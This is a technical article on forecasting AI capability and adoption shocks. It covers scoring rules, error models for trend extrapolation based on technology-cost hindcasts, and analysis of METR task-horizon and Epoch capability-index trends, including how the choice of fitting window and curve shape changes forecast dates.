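# Forecasting the timing of AI capability and adoption shocks at short and long horizons

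## What is forecast, how far ahead, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and how fast people and firms will adopt them. Research organisations, AI companies, investors, government agencies and members of public forecasting platforms produce these estimates. Some concern the next few weeks, such as whether a company will release its new model before the end of the month. Others concern the next half century, such as when machines will be able to do every human job. Officials use the estimates to set policy, and investors use them to allocate capital.

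An AI capability can exist years before it is used in the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by its authors, separates three stages. First, a capability exists, often only inside the company that built it. Then it enters products and workflows. Finally, it affects productivity, jobs or security on a scale that statisticians can measure. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

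### Shocks, levels and dates

A capability shock is a large difference between what AI systems can do on a given date and what someone had forecast for that date. An adoption shock is the same thing for the use of AI, or for spending on it. Suppose that 10% of firms use AI and analysts expect 14% in a year's time. A rise to 14% would not be a shock, even though use would have grown by two fifths, because the analysts expected it. It would be a shock if the figure were still 10%, since that is well below their forecast.

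How far an outcome must depart from a forecast to be surprising depends on the range the forecaster gave. An outcome of 17% is within a forecast of "11% to 19%, with 80% probability" but well outside "13% to 15%". If the forecaster gives only a single number, people can argue afterwards about whether the outcome was surprising.

The analysts in this example made a level forecast, meaning they predicted the value a measure would have on a given date. They could instead have made a date forecast by predicting when the share of firms would cross 14%. A date forecast can also be about an event, such as the release of a model. When a measure grows steadily, an error in the level can be converted into an error in the date, and vice versa.

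Say that a measure doubles every *d* months, and that on the forecast date it stands at *k* times the forecast value *F*. Then *s* months earlier it stood at *kF* × 2^(−*s*/*d*). Setting that equal to *F* gives 2^(*s*/*d*) = *k*, and so

*s* = *d* × log₂(*k*).

The measure reached the forecast level *s* months early. If the forecast was too low by a factor of 2, log₂(*k*) is 1, and a measure that doubles every 4 months reaches the level 4 months early, while one that doubles every 12 months reaches it 12 months early. If the forecast was too low by a factor of 10, the measure is about 13 months early in the first case and 40 in the second. If the forecast was too high, *k* is below 1, *s* is negative, and the measure reaches the level late. The calculation uses the measure's actual doubling time between the two dates, which may differ from the one the forecaster assumed.

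The same forecast can therefore be far off in level but close in date, and the faster the measure grows, the wider that gap becomes. When a measure grows slowly, a small error in level can mean a large error in date. If the use of some tool doubles every five years, a forecast that is only 10% too low (*k* = 1/0.9) is off by about nine months. For a measure that rises in a straight line, the date error in months is the error in points divided by the points gained per month.

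### How far ahead

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. People tend to use different methods at different horizons, though the boundaries are not strict.

| Forecast horizon | A typical question | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Will a company release a model this month, and will it lead a given benchmark? | Signs of an approaching release; prediction markets |
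| Months to two years | Where will a capability measure, or a company's revenue, stand next year? | Trend extrapolation (fitting a curve to past values and extending it); forecasting tournaments; surveys of firms; financial analysts' forecasts |
| Two to ten years | When will AI systems automate most AI research? | Structural models, which derive a forecast from assumed causes such as computing power and research labour; longer extrapolations; expert panels |
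| Decades | When will machines do all human work, and what will that do to the economy? | Surveys of AI researchers; structural models; diffusion curves from earlier technologies |

A forecast's horizon in calendar time is a rough guide to its difficulty, because measures grow at different rates. In two years, a measure that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 12 months grows fourfold.

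### Two measures of capability

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the task horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless said otherwise). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on most of 170 tasks, estimated the rest, and ran models on the same set, which stretched from one-second steps to 30-hour projects. For each model they then fitted the curve

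*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, β the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is exactly one half, so *h* is the task horizon. At an 80% success rate the horizons came out four to six times shorter.

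A two-hour task horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models usually finish several times faster than people do. The horizon doesn't cover all two-hour jobs, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program must be able to score them. The human times come from people who, like new hires, had no prior knowledge of the project. Even within this set of tasks, the 50% success rate is an average across tasks on which a model's reliability varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

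Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists the number of benchmarks as 41. The formula in its *Methodology* has the same S-shape. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without human times. For example, on a benchmark with difficulty 145.4 and a shallow slope, a model with capability 140 should score 39% and one with capability 150 should score 59%. On an equally difficult benchmark with a steep slope, the same models should score 25% and 72%, so that benchmark separates them better. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

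Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful, because its zero is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the task horizon when the index launched. The scores lean towards the best case because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, points out, the index uses the highest score a model has achieved on each benchmark across different settings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who set out the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that capability is not really one-dimensional and say they treated it that way for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

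### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the most common scoring rule is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 70% to a model release before July scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the release happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, she should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*.

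The log score has the same property. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave the release a 70% chance scores 0.36 if it happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules treat rare events differently, which matters here because shocks are by definition events that forecasters thought unlikely. If one forecaster gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened, their Brier scores would be 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores would be 4.6 and 6.9. A third forecaster who had called the event impossible would have an infinite log score.

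Level forecasts often give a full distribution, so each outcome can be placed at a percentile of its forecast. Over 20 forecasts, about two outcomes should land in each tenth of the distribution. If eight land in the top tenth, the forecasts were too low. If four land in the top tenth and four in the bottom, the middle was about right but the ranges were too narrow. This is a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster can pass it without being able to tell one model from another. For example, if a third of announced models arrive late, a forecaster who knows this can be calibrated by giving every announced model a one-third chance of arriving late.

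This is why a forecast's score needs to be compared with a baseline. Suppose an index stands at 150 and has been rising 15 points a year. A forecaster predicts 160 for next year, and it reaches 166, so her error is 6 points. A no-change forecast of 150 would have missed by 16, which makes hers look skillful. But a constant-growth forecast of 165 would have missed by only 1. For most AI measures, constant growth is the useful baseline, because almost any forecast beats no change when a measure is rising quickly.

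Averages of this sort don't show whether the errors cancel. Suppose two forecasters each make five quarterly forecasts, and the error is the outcome minus the forecast. The first has errors of +2, −1, −2, +1 and 0, which average to zero, so they are all noise. The second has errors of +3, +2, +4, +3 and +3. Her average squared error is 9.4, of which 9 comes from bias (the average error of 3, squared) and 0.4 from scatter around that average. A run of errors with the same sign is called a persistent error. Pooling many forecasters reduces the noise but not a bias they share.

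The measurements themselves have both faults. METR estimated a task horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. By the conversion above, that interval spans about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 4 months. It is too wide to show whether a forecast of 8 or 30 hours was right.

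Kwa and colleagues found that part of this uncertainty is common to all models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimated task horizon. If all horizons are too high by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, so they trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it. But such an error does change the date at which the trend reaches a given threshold. With their doubling time of about seven months, a tenfold error would move that date by about 23 months.

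### Why long-range forecasts are seldom scored

It takes ten years to score a ten-year forecast, and few people wrote down scorable ones ten years ago. Sarma and colleagues observe that past predictions of human-level AI were mostly informal, with vague targets and nobody keeping track. Several forecasts that come due together also give less evidence than their number suggests. If progress is faster than expected, a forecaster's predictions for a dozen benchmarks will probably all be too low, so they amount to closer to one piece of evidence than twelve.

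The measure may also change before a forecast can be scored. Extrapolating their trend, Kwa and colleagues forecast a task horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Since then METR (2026) has re-estimated 14 models on a new suite of tasks, with results generally inside the old confidence intervals, and has corrected a statistical mistake. By mid-2026 it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks for another revision published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). These revisions improve the measure, but whoever scores the 2025 forecast will have to choose which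 version of the task horizon it was about. The ECI has a milder version of this problem, because Epoch refits the whole index as data arrive and the scores of old models shift a little. The problem is worse for single benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues write that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish them.

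Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, has no agreed measure. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires deployment as well as ability, but that alone makes a 69-year gap hard to explain, and the RAND reviewers attribute much of it to the wording of the questions. If someone announced in 2040 that AGI had arrived, the scorer's choice of definition would determine whether any of these forecasts counted as correct.

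Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which resolve sooner. These can expose a bad model of progress without a twenty-year wait. But success in them doesn't prove that a model is sound, because a forecaster who predicts benchmark scores a year ahead very well may still be badly calibrated about an event that has never happened.

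## How the errors of trend forecasts grow with time

AI measures are too new for anyone to have scored a ten-year extrapolation of them. Price records for transistors, plastics and solar panels go back much further, so a researcher can pick a past year, extrapolate from the data available by then, and compare the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies. They wanted a formula for the likely size of a trend extrapolation's error at each forecast horizon, so that forecasters could attach error bands to new forecasts.

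### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year then follows a straight line. A change of −0.10 in the logarithm is a fall of roughly 10%. They assume that

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. In such a process shocks last. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 15% dearer this year, the best guess for next year starts from the higher price. The more familiar method is to draw a straight line through the logged prices, which amounts to treating the 15% as a temporary departure and expecting next year's price to be back on the line. Errors then don't pile up as the horizon lengthens.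 Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the last *m* yearly changes. Their average is

μ̂ = [*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)] / *m*,

because all the prices between the two ends of the window cancel out. The forecast for τ years ahead is *y*(*t*) + μ̂τ. The actual value will be *y*(*t*) + μτ plus whatever shocks arrive in the meantime, so

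error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ new shocks.

Each new shock has variance *K*², and if the shocks are independent, their sum has variance τ*K*². The estimated drift equals the true drift plus the average of *m* past shocks, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, which means the variances add. Dividing by *K*² gives the normalised squared error:

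τ + τ²/*m*.

Here is the case *m* = 5, in which the forecaster has six years of prices and therefore five yearly changes.

| Years ahead (τ) | Accumulated shocks (τ) | Misestimated drift (τ²/5) | Sum | Sum when *K* is also estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

At one year, almost all of the error comes from the new shock. Shocks and misestimated drift contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the window, and beyond that the drift contributes more. More history reduces only the drift error. With 20 past changes instead of 5, the ten-year sum falls from 30 to 15, but even an endless record would leave it at 10. The square root of the sum, multiplied by the size of a yearly shock, *K*, gives the typical error in the logarithm of the price. If yearly shocks are about 10%, the typical ten-year error for *m* = 5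 is √30 × 0.10, or 0.55, which is a factor of 1.7 in price.

The table's last column is needed because the forecaster doesn't know *K* either and has to estimate it from the same few changes. If those years happened to be calm, her estimate will be too low and her later errors will be very large relative to it. Farmer and Lafond show that estimating *K* multiplies the expected normalised squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is infinite for *m* = 3, 2 for *m* = 5 and only 1.07 for *m* = 33. For the same reason, the normalised errors follow Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

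### Hindcasting 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series of yearly costs, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and chose them mainly because the data existed. The series for chemicals end by the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972, while the solar series has 34 yearly prices ending in 2013. Among the technologies they kept, the series range in length from 8 years (sorbitol) to 79 (American milk). The logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year for DNA sequencing, 0.10 for solar panels and 0.02 for milk.

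The study excluded 13 technologies whose costs hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount, among them crude oil and nuclear power. This makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but the significance test used each whole series, including the years being forecast. Someone forecasting early in the history of nuclear power couldn't have known to exclude it, so real-time errors would probably have been somewhat larger than those in the study.

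For each remaining series, Farmer and Lafond took every possible starting year, estimated the drift from the previous five changes, and forecast every later year in the record. This method, called hindcasting, produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. The count overstates the evidence because a long series yields far more forecasts than a short one. By the paper's counting rule, milk alone supplies 2,701 of them. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight didn't change the overall pattern. Forecasts from neighbouring years also share most of their data, so to judge whether a mismatch was significant, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same overlaps.

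The simple formula failed this test. Observed squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, and the reason appears to be that shocks are not independent. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to precede another one. Yearly averages can create such a pattern even where the underlying prices have none. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's fresh disturbance:

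*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = μ + *v*(*t*) + θ*v*(*t* − 1).

They kept the same forecasts but recalculated the expected errors. With θ = 0.63 and *m* = 5, the sums of 1.2, 10 and 30 become about 1.2, 16 and 51.

With that correction, predicted errors matched observed errors at nearly all horizons from one to 20 years. At one and two years the observed errors were still visibly larger than predicted, though within the simulated range. Some agreement is expected, because 0.63 was chosen to fit the errors. But this one number had to fit 20 horizons, and there might have been no value that worked. The spread of the errors also followed the predicted *t* distribution closely enough to pass the paper's tests. However, estimating θ from the individual series gives an average of only 0.25, which does not fit the observed errors. The series may be too short to estimate θ properly. Or slow changes in the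 drift may inflate the errors, and the higher θ compensates for this.

Costs also tend to fall more slowly than forecast at long horizons. This bias is not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. There is some evidence for it beyond that, but it comes from fewer technologies.

Forecasts improved as the window lengthened, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window the authors could test on a reasonable number of series. If drifts had changed often and by a lot, older data would have made the forecasts worse. So the trends for this set of technologies were fairly stable, even though the records include several clear breaks.

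A different extrapolation rule wouldn't have helped much. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while Wright's law has them fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In 2013, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, compared six such laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's first, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's. A 2017 follow-up from the same group, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that when one of these two laws predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount, so averaging them would cancel little of the error. Experts have a mixed record at best. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades,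 and *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves beat expert estimates of energy costs.

### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also made a forecast of solar panel prices to 2030 that later data could test. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Using all 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. They gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their parameters imply a central forecast for 2030 of about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% band from $0.02 to $1.18.

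For 2021, the same calculation gives a central forecast of 45% of the 2013 price, with a band from 13% to 159%. The actual figure was 36%. The price fell from $0.73 to $0.27 per watt in 2021 dollars, according to Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend*, a copy of a series from Our World in Data. Percentages are safer to compare here than dollar prices because, according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price*, the figures from 2010 onward come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) and refer to panels sold in Europe.

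Prices then fell further. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* puts the global average price 75% below its 2017 level. Combining this with the Gapminder figures gives a rough estimate of about a sixth of the 2013 price, a level the central forecast doesn't reach until about 2031. Prices have therefore fallen faster than the central forecast, but they are still well within its error band. This is only a modest success, because the band is so wide that prices were unlikely to fall outside it. The central forecast was still more accurate than the width of the band gave reason to expect.

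The fall may now be slowing. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for IRENA, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) write that the cost of solar power has begun to stabilise. Their preliminary figures show panel prices rising by 5% to 14% in the first quarter of 2026. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes prices as roughly stable over the same period, after a steep fall from 2022 to 2025. With yearly shocks of about 15%, one flat year would not be unusual even if the trend of −10% continued, but it could also be the first year of a permanent slowdown.

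### When the growth rate changes

The formula has no term for a trend break, a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose that just after the forecast the drift changes from μ to μ + Δ. The cost then moves an extra Δ in the first year, another Δ in the second, and so on, which adds

Δτ

to the error. Shocks can be positive or negative and partly cancel, so their typical sum grows only with the square root of τ. The effect of the break grows in proportion to τ, and always in the same direction.

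Suppose the drift breaks by as much as a typical yearly shock (Δ = *K*), and the old drift was estimated from 20 past changes. After one year the break has added 1*K* to the error, which is too close to the typical error without a break (√1.05 *K*) for a forecaster to tell them apart. After five years the break has added 5*K*, compared with a typical error of 2.5*K* without one, and after ten years it has added 10*K*, compared with 3.9*K*. A forecaster who declares a break when the error is twice its typical size would have to wait five years on average.

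For a break half that size, she would have to wait 80 years. The wait grows so much because she knows the old drift only imperfectly. The effect of an error in μ̂ grows in proportion to τ, as the effect of a break does, so waiting doesn't help to separate the two. However long she waits, the ratio of the break's effect to the typical error stays below Δ√*m*/*K*, which is 2.2 in this case. For solar panels, with the 2013 parameters and even with independent shocks, it would take about 12 years to establish by this rule that prices had stopped falling.

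A single forecast with a misestimated drift will tend to miss on the same side at every long horizon, even without a break in the trend. Tests for persistent error need to allow for this, for example by comparing forecasts made at different times.

Updating the forecast each year reduces the error gradually. If *a* of the *m* changes in the window come from after the break, the estimated drift has on average moved *a*/*m* of the way to its new value. With a five-year window, the expected one-year-ahead errors after a break are Δ, 0.8Δ, 0.6Δ, 0.4Δ and 0.2Δ. The forecaster's errors therefore tend to be in the same direction for five years in a row, even though she updates the forecast correctly every year. A shorter window adapts faster but makes τ²/*m* larger.

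Solar panel prices show how hard it is to choose a window. In the Gapminder data, the price barely moved between 2004 and 2008, staying at a little over $4 per watt. In 2008, extrapolating the previous five changes would have given a forecast of $3.63 for 2013, and extrapolating from all the data since 1980 would have given $2.89. The actual price in 2013 was $0.73. The longer window gave the better forecast, as it generally did in the hindcasts, but that forecast was still about four times the actual price. A change of data source in 2010 may account for a little of the gap.

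Forecasters sometimes have reason to prefer recent data. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launch costs, reports a statistical test suggesting that since 2010 costs have fallen faster for a given increase in cumulative payload. Its central forecast assumes that payload will keep growing at its 2010 to 2025 rate, and predicts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The study also repeats the forecast with growth rates from the last 10 and the last 30 years, which is sensible when nobody can be sure which period the future will resemble.

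### From costs to AI measures

The reasoning about errors carries over to any measure that grows at a roughly constant percentage rate and whose shocks persist. The first difficulty for AI is that the series are short. METR's first task-horizon trend covered six years, from 2019 to 2025. The trend rests on many models, but if shocks accumulate, extra models within the same years improve only the estimate of *K*. They don't improve the estimate of the drift, which still depends only on the two ends of the window. With *m* = 6, the normalised squared error is 2.7 at two years and 9.2 at five. A forecaster who thinks that growth sped up in 2024 and discards everything earlier has perhaps two years of data, which raises the five-year figure to 17.5.

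The forecast depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if progress follows the 2024–2025 trend, AI will reach a one-month task horizon sooner than the whole series implies, with half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

AI measures also improve much faster than the costs in the hindcasts fell. The natural logarithm of a task horizon that doubles every seven months rises by 1.19 a year, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies had larger shocks, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the speed of improvement. Nobody knows whether this holds for AI capabilities, because there is no comparable collection of independent capability measures with decades of data. If it did, a typical yearly shock to the task horizon would be a factor of 2.5.

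Breaks in the trend can be correspondingly large. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the task horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, the old trend would then overestimate it by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 5.9 after three. If confidence intervals were as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, uncertainty in measuring a single model could hide the entire first-year shortfall. Unlike the shocks in the random walk, such measurement errors need not last, but they do distort a forecast that starts from the latest value.

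Unlike costs, many AI measures have a ceiling. If a benchmark score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, a straight line reaches 100% the next year and 120% the year after. One remedy is to extrapolate log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction, because this quantity has no upper limit. Repeating the same yearly gain in this quantity takes the score to 91% and then 97%. The S-shaped curves behind the task horizon and the ECI serve a similar purpose. The percentage of firms that use AI also has a ceiling, but adoption trends call for caution even well below it. Farmer and Lafond tested only costs, and in exploratory work they found that production was more likely to depart systematically from exponential growth.

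A dollar per watt also means much the same at $4 as at $0.40. This is not true of all costs (the television sets in their data improved greatly over the years), and for capabilities the changing meaning of the unit is a basic problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the task horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks. They estimated the curve relating difficulty for AI to the logarithm of human time from the data, instead of assuming a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if AI systems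 improved at a steady rate on the underlying scale of difficulty, their task horizons would rise very quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down, and a forecaster working with the logarithm of the horizon would see two trend breaks.

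## Extrapolating capability trends over months and years

Most forecasts of AI capability over the next year or two extend a straight line fitted to past models. The harder part is choosing which models to include, and for the task horizon that choice can move a forecast date by almost a year and a half.

### Fitting the line

Kwa and colleagues take the logarithm of each model's task horizon and regress it on the date when the company first announced the model:

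log *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date).

The slope *b* is a growth rate, and the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *b*. The fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240) over the period from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. Because the regression uses logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same whether a model's horizon is 4 minutes or 4 hours. A regression in plain minutes would depend almost entirely on the last few models.

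The trend line includes only models that were at the frontier when they came out. Companies also often release smaller, cheaper models, and including those would mix progress at the frontier with decisions about which products to offer. The restriction introduces a small bias into the trend, because a model whose measured horizon is too high by luck is more likely to count as a frontier model.

Even in the original paper, the horizon of o3, the newest data point, was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). The paper suggested that progress may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

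### The choice of window

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three windows, on both its original and revised task suites. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

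On either suite, growth is faster over shorter windows. The change of tasks also makes the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper, because it cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 196.5-day figure is close to the old one partly because its trend line still uses the original values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't rerun.

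The January figures also contain a mistake, which METR corrected in March. Its software had made each model's success curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026), this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, by up to 20% for recent models. The January doubling times are therefore probably a little too short.

A worked example shows what the window does to a forecast. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its horizon in the January table is 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. The slowest and fastest trends on the revised suite give

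320 × 2^(73/196.5) ≈ 414 minutes, or 6.9 hours, and

320 × 2^(73/88.6) ≈ 566 minutes, or 9.4 hours.

METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. Both forecasts were too low, probably by somewhat more than it seems, because the 320-minute figure predates the correction. A 12-hour horizon came about a month earlier than the fast trend implied and about five months earlier than the slow trend implied.

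The Opus 4.6 estimate is only weak evidence for the fast trend, because its confidence interval, from about 5 to 66 hours, easily includes both forecasts. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slow trend. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not.

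The choice of window matters far more at longer range. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 31 times that of Opus 4.5, or almost five doublings. The fast trend reaches it in February 2027 and the slow one in July 2028. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles about every 161 days, from 1.4 at 73 days to 4.8 after a year and 23 after two.

The details of how METR computes a horizon have comparatively little effect on forecast dates. METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting success rates to task length, and the reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% reduction is 0.62 of a doubling, which delays every date by about two months on the fast trend and four on the slow one.

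Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) use the middle window in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start building software that they now buy. They fitted METR's time-horizon data for frontier models from 2023 to April 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days. Their trend line reaches a horizon of one working month around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The range reflects which models are in the fit and leaves out the uncertainty about METR's tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by a year.

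Their fit to all models since 2019 gives November 2028, four months later than the slow trend above. The dates differ because the fitted line passes below the newest models, while the calculation above started from Opus 4.5 itself. Starting from the newest model is better if shocks to capability last, as they do in a random walk, but the fitted line is safer if that model's score was partly luck.

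### Testing old trends on new models

Malo and colleagues also tested an earlier trend by fitting a line to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 only, then using it to predict the horizons of the eight frontier models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, which puts the models about eight months ahead of the line at a doubling time of 129 days.

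A January 2026 essay on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper's publication. A doubling time of 207 days would give only a 2.5-fold increase over that period. Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models alone, which would give a 3.8-fold increase.

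| Trend | Forecast horizon | Measured value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days, from Opus 4.5 | 73 days | 1.3 |
| 196.5 days, from Opus 4.5 | 73 days | 1.7 |
| 143 days, from the 2025 paper | 9 months | 1.6 |
| 207 days, from the 2025 paper | 9 months | 2.4 |
| Line through 2023–2024 models | up to about 16 months | 3.6 (median of 8) |

Every error in the table has the same sign, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rows cover overlapping parts of the same period, from early 2025 to early 2026, and the eight misses in the last row all come from one trend line. A factor of 3.6 is also not very surprising. If yearly shocks to AI horizons were as large as the cost data in the last section suggest for something improving this fast, a forecaster with two years of data should expect a typical one-year error of about a factor of 3.

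The backtest also uses the revised task suite and METR's measured horizons, neither of which a forecaster would have had at the end of 2024 (METR published its first horizons the following March). A real forecaster's error could therefore have been larger or smaller than 3.6.

### A line, or the bottom of an S?

All these forecasts assume that the horizon grows exponentially. METR defends this assumption by arguing that an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It sees no sign of the slowdown that would justify a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. The lower part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

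*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) takes the other side, and fits METR's horizons with the curve

*h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂),

where *d* is the release date, γ the ceiling and σ the S-shaped function from earlier. Its explanation is that the basic abilities of language models grew exponentially for a while and then levelled off, and that rapid gains in reasoning kept the total rising for a time. On this account the fast trend since 2024 is the middle of a second S-curve, and a forecaster who extends it will overshoot once the gains from reasoning run out.

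The paper presents the fit as a way to find the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, and doesn't claim that it forecasts accurately. An inflection point still implies a forecast, because the horizon at that point is half its ceiling and can only double once more. If the inflection had come at Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, no model would ever exceed 640. METR's highest estimate so far, for a model of April 2026, is 17.4 hours, or 1,044 minutes. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, but this estimate would have to be very far off for the inflection to have come that early. A later inflection remains possible. The paper also minimises squared errors in minutes rather than in log minutes, which gives the newest and noisiest models most of the influence over where the fit places the inflection.

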